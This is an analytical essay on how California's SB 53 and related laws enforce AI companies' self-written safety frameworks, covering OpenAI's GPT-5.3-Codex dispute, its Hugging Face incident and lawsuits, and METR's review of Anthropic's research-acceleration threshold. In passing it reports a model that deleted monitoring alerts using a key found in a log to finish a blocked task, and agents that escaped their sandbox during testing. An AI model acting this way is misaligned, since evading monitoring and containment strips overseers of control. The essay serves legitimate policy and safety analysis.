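Since January 1, 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has required each large AI company to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. The state's Attorney General can seek a fine if a company does not. The law sets no capability thresholds and prescribes no safeguards. A company's safety commitments are therefore enforceable, but a commitment that depends on the company's own conclusions may still be very hard to break.

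### What SB 53 requires

The law's strictest duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, each company's framework must describe its approach to ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally. The law leaves the substance to the company, so a judgment clause would probably satisfy the requirement on thresholds as long as the company explained how it makes the judgment.

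The duty to "comply with" the framework has no exception for honest mistakes. The law also bars any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from a company's models, how the company manages that risk, or whether it has followed its framework. But this ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. Good faith is a test of honesty, like the one the court applied to Mattei's leases, so executives who have deceived themselves can pass it but still fail the reasonableness test.

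Suppose a company promises a filter if it determines that a model is dangerous (form C), and then releases a dangerous model without one.

| What the company did | Duty to follow the framework | Ban on false statements |
|---|---|---|
| Determined that the model was dangerous and said so | Broken | Kept, unless it also claimed to have complied |
| Determined that the model was dangerous and announced that it was harmless | Broken | Broken |
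| Reasonably and honestly concluded that it was harmless, and said so | Kept | Kept |
| Unreasonably but honestly concluded that it was harmless, and said so | Kept | Broken, if the error was material |

In the last case, the company has kept its promise and would face no penalty under a judgment clause alone, but the state can fine it for what it told the public.

The company can't easily avoid this by saying nothing, because it must publish a report by the day it releases a new model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. The company could word the results as opinions, but a court would have to decide whether to treat them the way the U.S. Supreme Court treated opinions in *Omnicare*.

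Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report left about 50,000 contractors off its list of people with unfiltered access. The omission shows how the reasonableness test might work without anyone having to decide how dangerous the models were. If the Attorney General considered the omission materially misleading, honesty alone would not excuse the company. A court would also ask whether it was reasonable for Anthropic not to notice that the contractors' platforms were running without filters.

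### Who can get the evidence

SB 53 also partly addresses opacity. A company may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore still find what the company redacted from the public version.

Employees who assess or manage these risks can report a violation to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them or use a contract to stop them. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. These protections help a tester who thinks a determination was wrong but cannot publish confidential results. The section covers reports to authorities and certain colleagues, but it does not cover reports to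 the press.

Only the Attorney General can sue for the law's fines, which reach $1 million per violation. An earlier version would have required yearly outside audits of compliance from 2030, according to a California State Assembly analysis, but the final law does not. According to a later Assembly analysis, amendments cut the maximum fine from $10 million and added the exception for honest and reasonable statements.

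### The first dispute: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The company wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the marks on all three of the company's cyber tests.

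At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires, among other things, safeguards against misalignment when the company uses such a model internally on a large scale. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work. The Midas Project read High cyber capability as the only condition for requiring the safeguards. OpenAI had treated the model as High and did not appear to have the safeguards in place, so the group accused it of breaking its framework and SB 53. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance", as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

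OpenAI's reading adds a second condition. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could "give the impression" that High cyber capability was enough to require these safeguards. It explained that it had meant a model needs them when it has High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability.

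OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that such monitoring did not prevent harm in a way that would be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". It claimed that the standard did not apply, not that it had met it. Whether the standard applied depends on what the framework meant and, if OpenAI's reading is correct, on what the model could do.

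### What the framework meant

Outsiders can form a view on this from the published text. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher, whose organisation made the accusation, reports that Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

The best evidence for OpenAI's explanation would be a record from before the release, such as a draft, minutes or an earlier decision, showing that autonomy was already a condition. Without one, it looks as though the company noticed the problem only when a model triggered the requirement. But OpenAI may well have intended the narrower rule all along. The rule is sensible, because a model that can hack but can't work alone for long is less likely to succeed in sabotaging its developer.

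A court might give that intention little weight. The law requires companies to publish their frameworks so that others know what they have promised, and readers can't know what a company meant but left unstated. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, and doing the same here would favour the Midas Project. OpenAI could argue that the state should not fine anyone for breaking an unclear rule, but this defence is weaker because OpenAI wrote the rule.

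The ambiguity would help OpenAI more against a charge of misleading the public. If its reading was wrong but reasonable, its statement that it had complied could fall within the exception for honest and reasonable statements. The duty to follow the framework has no such exception, so OpenAI could still have broken the law.

SB 53 allowed OpenAI to change the rule in its framework at any time, provided that it published any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. OpenAI presented its note as a clarification and promised to make the meaning more explicit in future versions. If the note was a material change, OpenAI had to publish the revised framework by early March. The April 2025 text was still current in August, when OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole document.

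### Whether the model could work alone

An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy evaluations, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI used proxies because it had neither a threshold nor a robust test for long-range autonomy, as it admitted in the system card. One proxy was TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

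The system card contains evidence on both sides. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated cyberattacks, compared with 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In one exercise, the model set off so many alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI later closed the loophole. OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours of analysis.

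However, the security company Irregular tested whether the model could plan and carry out multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints, and the model solved none of the challenges. In Irregular's other tests, when the model stopped without an answer, it had often given up or asked for hints against its instructions.

More tests would settle the matter only if somebody first decided how much independence counts as long-range autonomy. If OpenAI had defined it as completing half of a set of tasks that take a skilled person a week, an investigator could look at the test results and at records of how long the model had worked unattended inside the company. Without such a definition, an investigator could show at most that OpenAI's experts did not believe their own conclusion, or that no competent expert could have reached it.

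OpenAI also handled its uncertainty about the two abilities in opposite ways. It could not rule out High cyber capability, so it applied the safeguards, as form D would require. It had no evidence of long-range autonomy, so it did not apply the safeguards, as form C would allow. If it had tried to rule out long-range autonomy, it would have struggled without a robust test. The Midas Project similarly argued that OpenAI could not prove the absence of an ability when its previous, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work.

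The difference may be because the cyber tests had passing scores and autonomy had none. But if a company applies a safeguard only after a model passes a test, it has a reason to do less when there is no test.

The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. A second article by Nolan, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), quoted Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, who said the responsible model "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asked where the safeguards were now. The attack involved newer models, so it proves little about GPT-5.3-Codex. But because those models had operated by themselves for days, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue that its own reading did not require the safeguards for them.

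Several experts also told Nolan that the models appeared to have crossed the Critical threshold, which should have halted their development. Johnston agreed, on what he called a "plain reading", but noted that part of the definition refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels", so the flaws the models exploited might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether they met the standard.

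### What California did next

In February, the Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The formal investigation that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced in August concerned the Hugging Face attack, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office served OpenAI with a subpoena in late September.

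SB 53 did not clearly require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. As KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains, companies must report critical safety incidents, which generally means those that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. An incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED takes this exclusion to cover OpenAI's test, but it arguably does not, because the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception.

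California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute, both much older than SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and to test them in secure environments. He alleges that the company actually "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped.

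These allegations mostly concern facts. A court can determine whether monitoring was running, and what OpenAI had told people about it, without deciding whether the models had reached a threshold. That makes the allegations easier to prove than a claim that the Safety Advisory Group misjudged a model's autonomy.

The suit also shows that an Attorney General can subpoena evidence a researcher would never see, but may have to go to court to get it. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Bonta says the company answered with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, as Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations in a trial.

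Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. They ask for court orders rather than fines in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Only the Attorney General can collect SB 53's fines, so general laws like this one may be the best route for private groups to challenge a company's safety practices.

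### The binding document and the famous one

A critic who wants to use SB 53 first has to establish which document the law requires the company to follow. Anthropic supported the bill, but shortly before it took effect, published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes this framework as significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The RSP, which contains most of the detailed promises, remains voluntary.

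If Anthropic published a Risk Report two months late, it would break the RSP but not necessarily California law. The state would have to show that the compliance framework contained the same promise, or that the RSP also counts as a framework under the law. The second argument has some basis, because SB 53 defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risks, whatever the company calls them. But Anthropic could reply that the law requires it to publish and follow only one framework, and that it chose the compliance framework.

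The ban on false statements covers what a company says about catastrophic risk anywhere, including in a voluntary Risk Report. If Anthropic wrote in such a report that its monitors covered all internal use of a model while knowing that they covered only half, it could face a fine under SB 53 even if the RSP had no legal force.

OpenAI's position is less clear. In February, Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as binding under SB 53. In July, two months after OpenAI published its separate Frontier Governance Framework, Nolan called the Preparedness Framework "a voluntary commitment". If OpenAI faces a claim about a model released after May, the parties may have to argue about which framework applies before they can address its meaning.

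### New York and the European Union

The RAISE Act, as passed by New York's legislature, would have relied less on companies' own promises. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill would have required companies to take reasonable precautions and avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. A company could have broken that rule while following its own framework perfectly, because a court would judge the risk for itself.

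New York's governor signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Gallagher now describes both as laws that require companies to publish frameworks and follow them. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state cannot yet fine anyone under it.

Nolan notes that the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable models to adopt such a policy since August 2025. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories agree to write down and justify their criteria for deciding whether each major risk is acceptable, and these criteria must include measurable tiers. A company that wrote only "if we determine that the risk is acceptable" would not meet these requirements.

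Under the EU's AI Act, a company still chooses its criteria, but the European Commission can question them. California's duty to comply only requires a company to follow its own framework. The Commission can also judge whether the company's approach to risk was good enough, demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date when the Commission could begin to impose fines for intentional or negligent violations, up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the limit would be $600 million, 600 times California's maximum for a single violation.

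### Consumer deception law

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that deceives consumers, even if no AI law applies. Duball mentions reports at the end of September 2026 that the agency was likely to escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers (*OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

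The FTC has long treated a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company lied. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If an AI company advertised that its safeguards stop nearly all dangerous requests, the FTC could ask what tests the company had run beforehand, and a sincere belief would not be enough.

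This approach suits claims about products better than determinations in a framework. Few people choose a chatbot because of what its developer concluded about automated AI research, so a company could argue that the statement did not matter to consumers. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for this kind of deception unless it has first obtained an order against the company and the company has broken that order. Still, an order could require a company to support its future safety claims with evidence.

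The table compares who can act under each law in December 2026.

| Law | What it can test | Who can enforce it | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Whether a company followed its framework and described its risks honestly and reasonably | California's Attorney General | Yes |
| RAISE Act | Whether a company followed its framework | New York State | From January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Whether a company assessed and reduced major risks adequately | European Commission | Yes |
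| FTC Act | Whether a company misled consumers | FTC | Yes |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Whether a company acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively | Attorney General and some private plaintiffs | Yes |

### Does the law reward vague promises?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company commits to ten specific safeguards, each with a 5% chance of failing in a given year, while a competitor commits only to "appropriate measures". If the failures are independent, the first company has about a 40% chance of breaking the law that year. The competitor has almost none, though it may be doing much less to prevent a disaster.

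Johnston complained that SB 53 sets a very low floor, since a company can adopt whatever plan it likes and change it later, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Gallagher sees Anthropic's compliance framework as the predictable result. If the most safety-conscious company treats the law as a reason to minimise its commitments, she argues, the others will do the same. Audits would not help, because an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with the framework.

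The fine is probably too small to be what makes companies cautious. Gallagher reports that Anthropic was approaching $20 billion in annual revenue, and at that rate it would earn $1 million in about 26 minutes. A finding that it had broken the law would hurt it more, through lost trust and perhaps further lawsuits, and so would an investigation in which outsiders read its internal messages. These risks give a lawyer reviewing a draft framework good reason to replace "we will" with "we may", whatever the maximum fine is.

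Keeping the voluntary RSP separate from the binding document has one advantage. If Anthropic could be fined for breaking any sentence of the RSP, it would presumably have removed the more ambitious promises. As it is, the public can see those promises, and the ban on false statements discourages the company from lying about whether it keeps them. But the law requires Anthropic to follow only the weaker document and leaves the RSP to the company's discretion.

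Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive requirements for companies may be a strength. Ball argues that the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to define the best standards. Companies defend judgment clauses with a similar argument, but in both cases it does not justify letting a company write the standard it has to meet.

One alternative is to let someone other than the company write the standards. Gallagher points to financial reporting in the United States, where an independent board of experts writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI. The government would set the outcomes it wants, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving them. ARI would give the task to federal agencies, which could turn the best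 commitments companies have already made into minimum requirements for everyone. A company would then gain nothing by leaving such a commitment out of its own framework.

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it also urged California to require companies to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen their security. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, said such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors that cannot afford to comply, though he thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). SB 53 already reduces this disadvantage for smaller companies, because a start-up with sales below $500 million does not have to publish a framework.

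A legislature could set minimum content for every framework without requiring a test score. It could require each one to state who makes each determination, what evidence would change it, and which safeguards apply until the company has made that determination. Under such a rule, OpenAI would have had to decide before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex what counted as long-range autonomy and what to do while it had no good way to measure that autonomy.

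## What happened when outsiders tested Anthropic's judgment on AI-accelerated research?

OpenAI had no definition of long-range autonomy when it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked it. In 2026 Anthropic faced a similar question about whether AI was dramatically speeding up its research, but its definition included a number. Anthropic had also published its reasoning and let METR compare it with private data. Informed people still disagreed about the answer, and Anthropic's own answer changed between August and November.

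| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| August 14 | Anthropic publishes a Risk Report concluding that it has not met the threshold |
| October 26 | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public |
| November 2 | It amends the filing to add that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR publishes an assessment of Anthropic's research and a review of the August report |
| November 6 | Ajeya Cotra writes that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already |
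| November 9 | Anthropic writes in a system card that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has not met it |
| November 10 | Anthropic amends the filing again and announces that it has determined the threshold met |
| November 30 | Anthropic's chief executive announces a pause in the general release of new advanced models |

### What counts as doubling

Under Anthropic's policy, the company considers the threshold met "if we determine" that one of two things is true. The first is that its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Neither Anthropic nor METR thought the models were there yet, so the argument was about the second, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". It has three parts:

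- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The pace must also be double the fastest it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that much of the doubling comes from automating research or engineering, and not from other causes such as more staff or computing power.
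- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Anthropic explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power to train a model and their methods become 3 times as efficient, which together equal a 9-fold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the total gain is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. An 18-fold gain would be twice a normal year's gain but equal only about 1.3 years of normal progress.

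Anthropic also warns in the policy that this is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why the difference is so large. If computing power still grows threefold in Anthropic's example, efficiency has to improve 27-fold for the total to reach 81-fold, which means fitting three normal years of better methods into one year.

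Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so tripling the pace of discovery takes more than three times the labour. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which output grows with the square root of both labour and computing power. With the same computing power, tripling output takes 9 times the labour. She estimates that an overall doubling takes 4 to 9 times the labour at first, and perhaps 10 times today, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

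The median estimate in Anthropic's February survey was that staff were twice as productive. Under the same model, they would improve methods about 1.4 times as fast, raising a normal year's 9-fold gain to about 14-fold, far short of 81-fold. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff now informally estimate that internal models speed them up about 12 times. That would be enough for a doubling under her assumptions, but people tend to judge their own productivity badly, and the model's square-root relationship is a rough guess about how research works.

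Anthropic changed this threshold in April 2026 and again on July 8, when it wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The July change ruled out counting a steady overall pace as a crossing, and the August report assessed the company's models as of a week later. The later dispute was about whether the overall pace had doubled, which would have mattered under either version, though the timing of the change could look convenient.

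### Two versions of the August report

In the public version of the Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that AI had sped up its research a great deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's production software. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic also wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

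The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below a factor of 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

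In Anthropic's example, progress at 1.97 times the usual pace would turn a 9-fold yearly gain into about a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at twice the pace. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those two apart. "Less than a factor of 2" was literally correct, but a reader could take it to mean 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

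Anthropic's public conclusion matched its private best guess, so there is no sign that it lied. The fault is closer to the one in *Omnicare*, where a sincere opinion could still mislead because of what the company left out. Readers would have treated "not met" as a close call if they had known that the estimate was almost exactly at the threshold and that Anthropic thought it might be over.

Readers of the public report could not have discovered this. The policy guarantees an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if Anthropic concludes that a model in it has crossed this threshold. In August, Anthropic had concluded the opposite, so no review was guaranteed, even though one would have helped if readers needed the private evidence to judge whether Anthropic was right. METR saw the private version because Anthropic chose to share it.

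METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". These findings are compatible because a warning must come before the danger to be useful. METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by that date, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

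### What METR measured

For its broader assessment, METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that their effort was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to the same paper.

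METR described its access to Anthropic's internal data as unprecedented. The data included test scores for unreleased models and forecasts of how a future model would perform. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score so researchers can compare models over several years. METR estimated that since October 2025, scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic had made about as much progress in the past year as in the previous two.

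After weighing this with its other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the real figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That range is far wider than it looks, because in the policy's example those figures correspond to yearly gains of about 17-fold and 729-fold.

Outsiders could hardly have made this estimate from public information. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that the public models alone could fit a different explanation, in which progress jumped when the first Mythos model appeared but the pace arguably did not change otherwise. The scores of internal models make that explanation hard to maintain. He also notes that Anthropic had estimated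 a speed-up of at least 1.5 in a system card about six weeks earlier, and about 1.7 in another, before METR estimated 1.9 with newer models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of it, perhaps 80%, but was substantially uncertain about this. It thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further.

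Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and the redactions did not affect every part of the question equally.

| What the policy asks | What METR could publish | What Anthropic kept private |
|---|---|---|
| Has progress doubled? | The benchmark estimate of 1.9 and its interval | A range of other evidence of acceleration |
| Did AI plausibly cause much of it? | The guess of 80% and the finding about compute | METR's reasons for attributing the current pace to AI |
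| Will the trend lead to more acceleration? | The finding that there was no obvious bottleneck | The analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models |

A critic can recalculate the first answer with a different method or starting date, but has to rely mainly on METR's word for the other two. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting the report, and he suggested that Congress obtain the full version. A congressional committee could ask whether the evidence supported the conclusion while protecting trade secrets from competitors.

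### Why people could honestly disagree

The confidence interval includes values above and below 2. If one treats it as a rough probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2. That is enough to declare the threshold crossed if a crossing only has to be plausible, but not if the company has to think it more likely than not or be 90% sure. Anthropic's policy does not state how sure the company has to be, so someone using any of these three standards could be applying it honestly.

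The estimate also depends on method, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 across the analyses METR tried. It fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, and METR offered two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent acceleration, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, so that comparing them hides real progress. The public data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

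METR compared the new pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the fastest extended pace without significant help from AI. Suppose that Anthropic's score used to rise by an average of 10 points a year and now rises by 19, or 1.9 times as fast. If the fastest earlier run of three model generations had reached 12 points a year, the new pace would be only about 1.6 times as fast as that run.

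Anthropic wrote in August that it was fairly confident the speed-up in 2025 had come mostly from causes other than AI, although it thought AI had since become a key reason the faster trend continued. If late 2025 counts as a period of progress without significant help from AI, and if that period lasted long enough, it raises the baseline that later progress has to double.

The policy's other comparison is with the pace Anthropic would expect today without significant help from AI. Doubling that pace may be harder than doubling the old average. Suppose again that the score rises by 19 points a year instead of 10, and that AI accounts for 80% of the extra 9 points. Without AI, the score would still rise by about 11.8 points a year, and 19 is only 1.6 times that. At that same 80% share, the score would have to rise by almost 27 points a year, or about 2.7 times the old average, to double the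 pace without AI.

The strict reading of the test has a good basis in the text, because the policy asks for double the pace under "both" comparisons. One could object that this reading is too strict, since the policy separately requires only that AI plausibly explains much of the doubling. That requirement would be odd if AI already had to produce the whole doubling by itself.

Cotra concluded from METR's published findings and the policy's wording that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. She summarised the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI had automated research. Cotra works at METR, but she was speaking for herself, did not take part in the project and had not seen the unredacted report.

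She and the colleagues who leaned the other way could both be correct if the pace was rising throughout. They were judging the position on July 15, while she was writing in November with data through October. She also relied on METR's central estimate. Someone who gave more weight to the figure of 1.4, or to the stricter comparison, could accept every number in METR's report and still disagree with her.

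METR's results also cover only well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade, whereas the threshold refers to AI capabilities in general. If models had improved twice as fast at writing programs that pass a test but only 1.2 times as fast at choosing which research to pursue, somebody would still have to decide how much weight each deserves, even though the threshold's definition includes a number.

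### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic announced its change of mind in documents for investors. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, is dated October 26. Zinner compared it with its two amendments. In the original, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". On November 2, it added that this had already happened.

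In the November 2 amendment, Anthropic also wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company based this on internal estimates and what it expected from future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, and it was still assessing the data. It also told investors that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors entirely by itself without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became technically possible.

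The phrase "may imminently meet" fits the policy awkwardly because a company can meet the threshold just by expecting its pace to double soon. Anthropic most likely thought a doubling was quite possible but was not yet confident enough to say it expected one, and it was up to Anthropic to decide how confident it needed to be.

Eight days later, in the second amendment, Anthropic announced that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on its "overall rate of progress" and on "what we expect from future models", not on how its current models had performed. The amendment dropped the sentence saying that Anthropic had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. Anthropic was still assessing the underlying data and promised further reports.

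The determination can be reconciled with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, because the card is about one model and the determination is about the company's future pace. Anthropic wrote in the card that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing its research staff. Anthropic could believe both that Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the pace of its research and that the models after it would.

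A good reason to let expectations count is that evidence can lag behind the research. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". Suppose that research done today shows up in benchmark scores six months later. If the pace of research doubled in January, a company that relied on those scores would see the first signs in July. By then it would have done as much research as used to take a year, and any safeguard meant to accompany the acceleration would be late.

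The drawback is that outsiders have less to check. METR could compare Anthropic's claims about past progress with its data. To check a claim about the future, outsiders would need the forecasts, which Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment along with other material. Zinner points out that the filing omits which future models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, and when.

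If Anthropic had written that it expected its capability score to rise by at least 20 points by November 2027, anyone with access to that score could later check whether it was right. As it is, if progress turns out to be 1.6 times the old pace, Anthropic can reply that its expectation was reasonable at the time. That mistake would be on the side of caution, but an equally vague expectation that progress would not double would be just as hard to refute and much more dangerous if wrong.

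The announcement was also easy to miss. On November 12, Zinner found no separate notice of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August report. The policy requires each Risk Report to discuss whether Anthropic has crossed its thresholds, but it does not clearly require an earlier announcement. The public may therefore have learned of the determination months sooner than it would have under the safety policy alone, because a company selling shares has to keep its prospectus accurate.

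### Whether Anthropic decided too late

METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July 15, almost four months before the determination. The policy didn't limit how long Anthropic could take to decide, and the threshold counted as unmet while it was undecided. If the policy had used form D, under which a duty applies unless the company has ruled the danger out, the close estimate in the private August report would probably have been enough to start the duties in August.

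It is still hard to argue that the August conclusion broke a commitment. Anthropic seems to have believed it. The published claim that the acceleration was below 2 matched the company's central estimate, although it left out how close that estimate was to 2. The conclusion can hardly have been unreasonable if most of the METR researchers who had seen the private evidence leaned the same way. A critic could fairly say that Anthropic described its judgment badly, but that criticism applies to the report rather than the determination.

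METR could make this complaint because the definition included a number. If Anthropic had promised to act on "dramatic acceleration" without defining it, METR could have said that the report sounded too reassuring, but it could not have compared 1.97 with "less than a factor of 2". The same number also let Anthropic describe a close call as a negative result and still be technically correct. That would be harder if a company had to publish its central estimate and range along with its verdict.

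Defenders of judgment clauses can point out that Anthropic eventually decided against itself, relying on its forecasts to reach the more cautious conclusion while METR's public evidence was still ambiguous. Given a range from 1.3 to 3 and a central benchmark estimate of 1.9, it could have kept saying the threshold was unmet, and METR would have had trouble proving otherwise. A score of 1.9 would not have triggered a form A promise tied to a measured score of 2.

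The order of events does not show that METR or Cotra changed Anthropic's mind. Before either of them published, the company had told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold. Anthropic redacted METR's assessment before publication, so it must have known at least some of the findings by then, and they may have influenced it. But newer internal models, better forecasts or advice from lawyers working on the share offering could equally explain the change. Anthropic cited only its expectations and its overall rate of progress.

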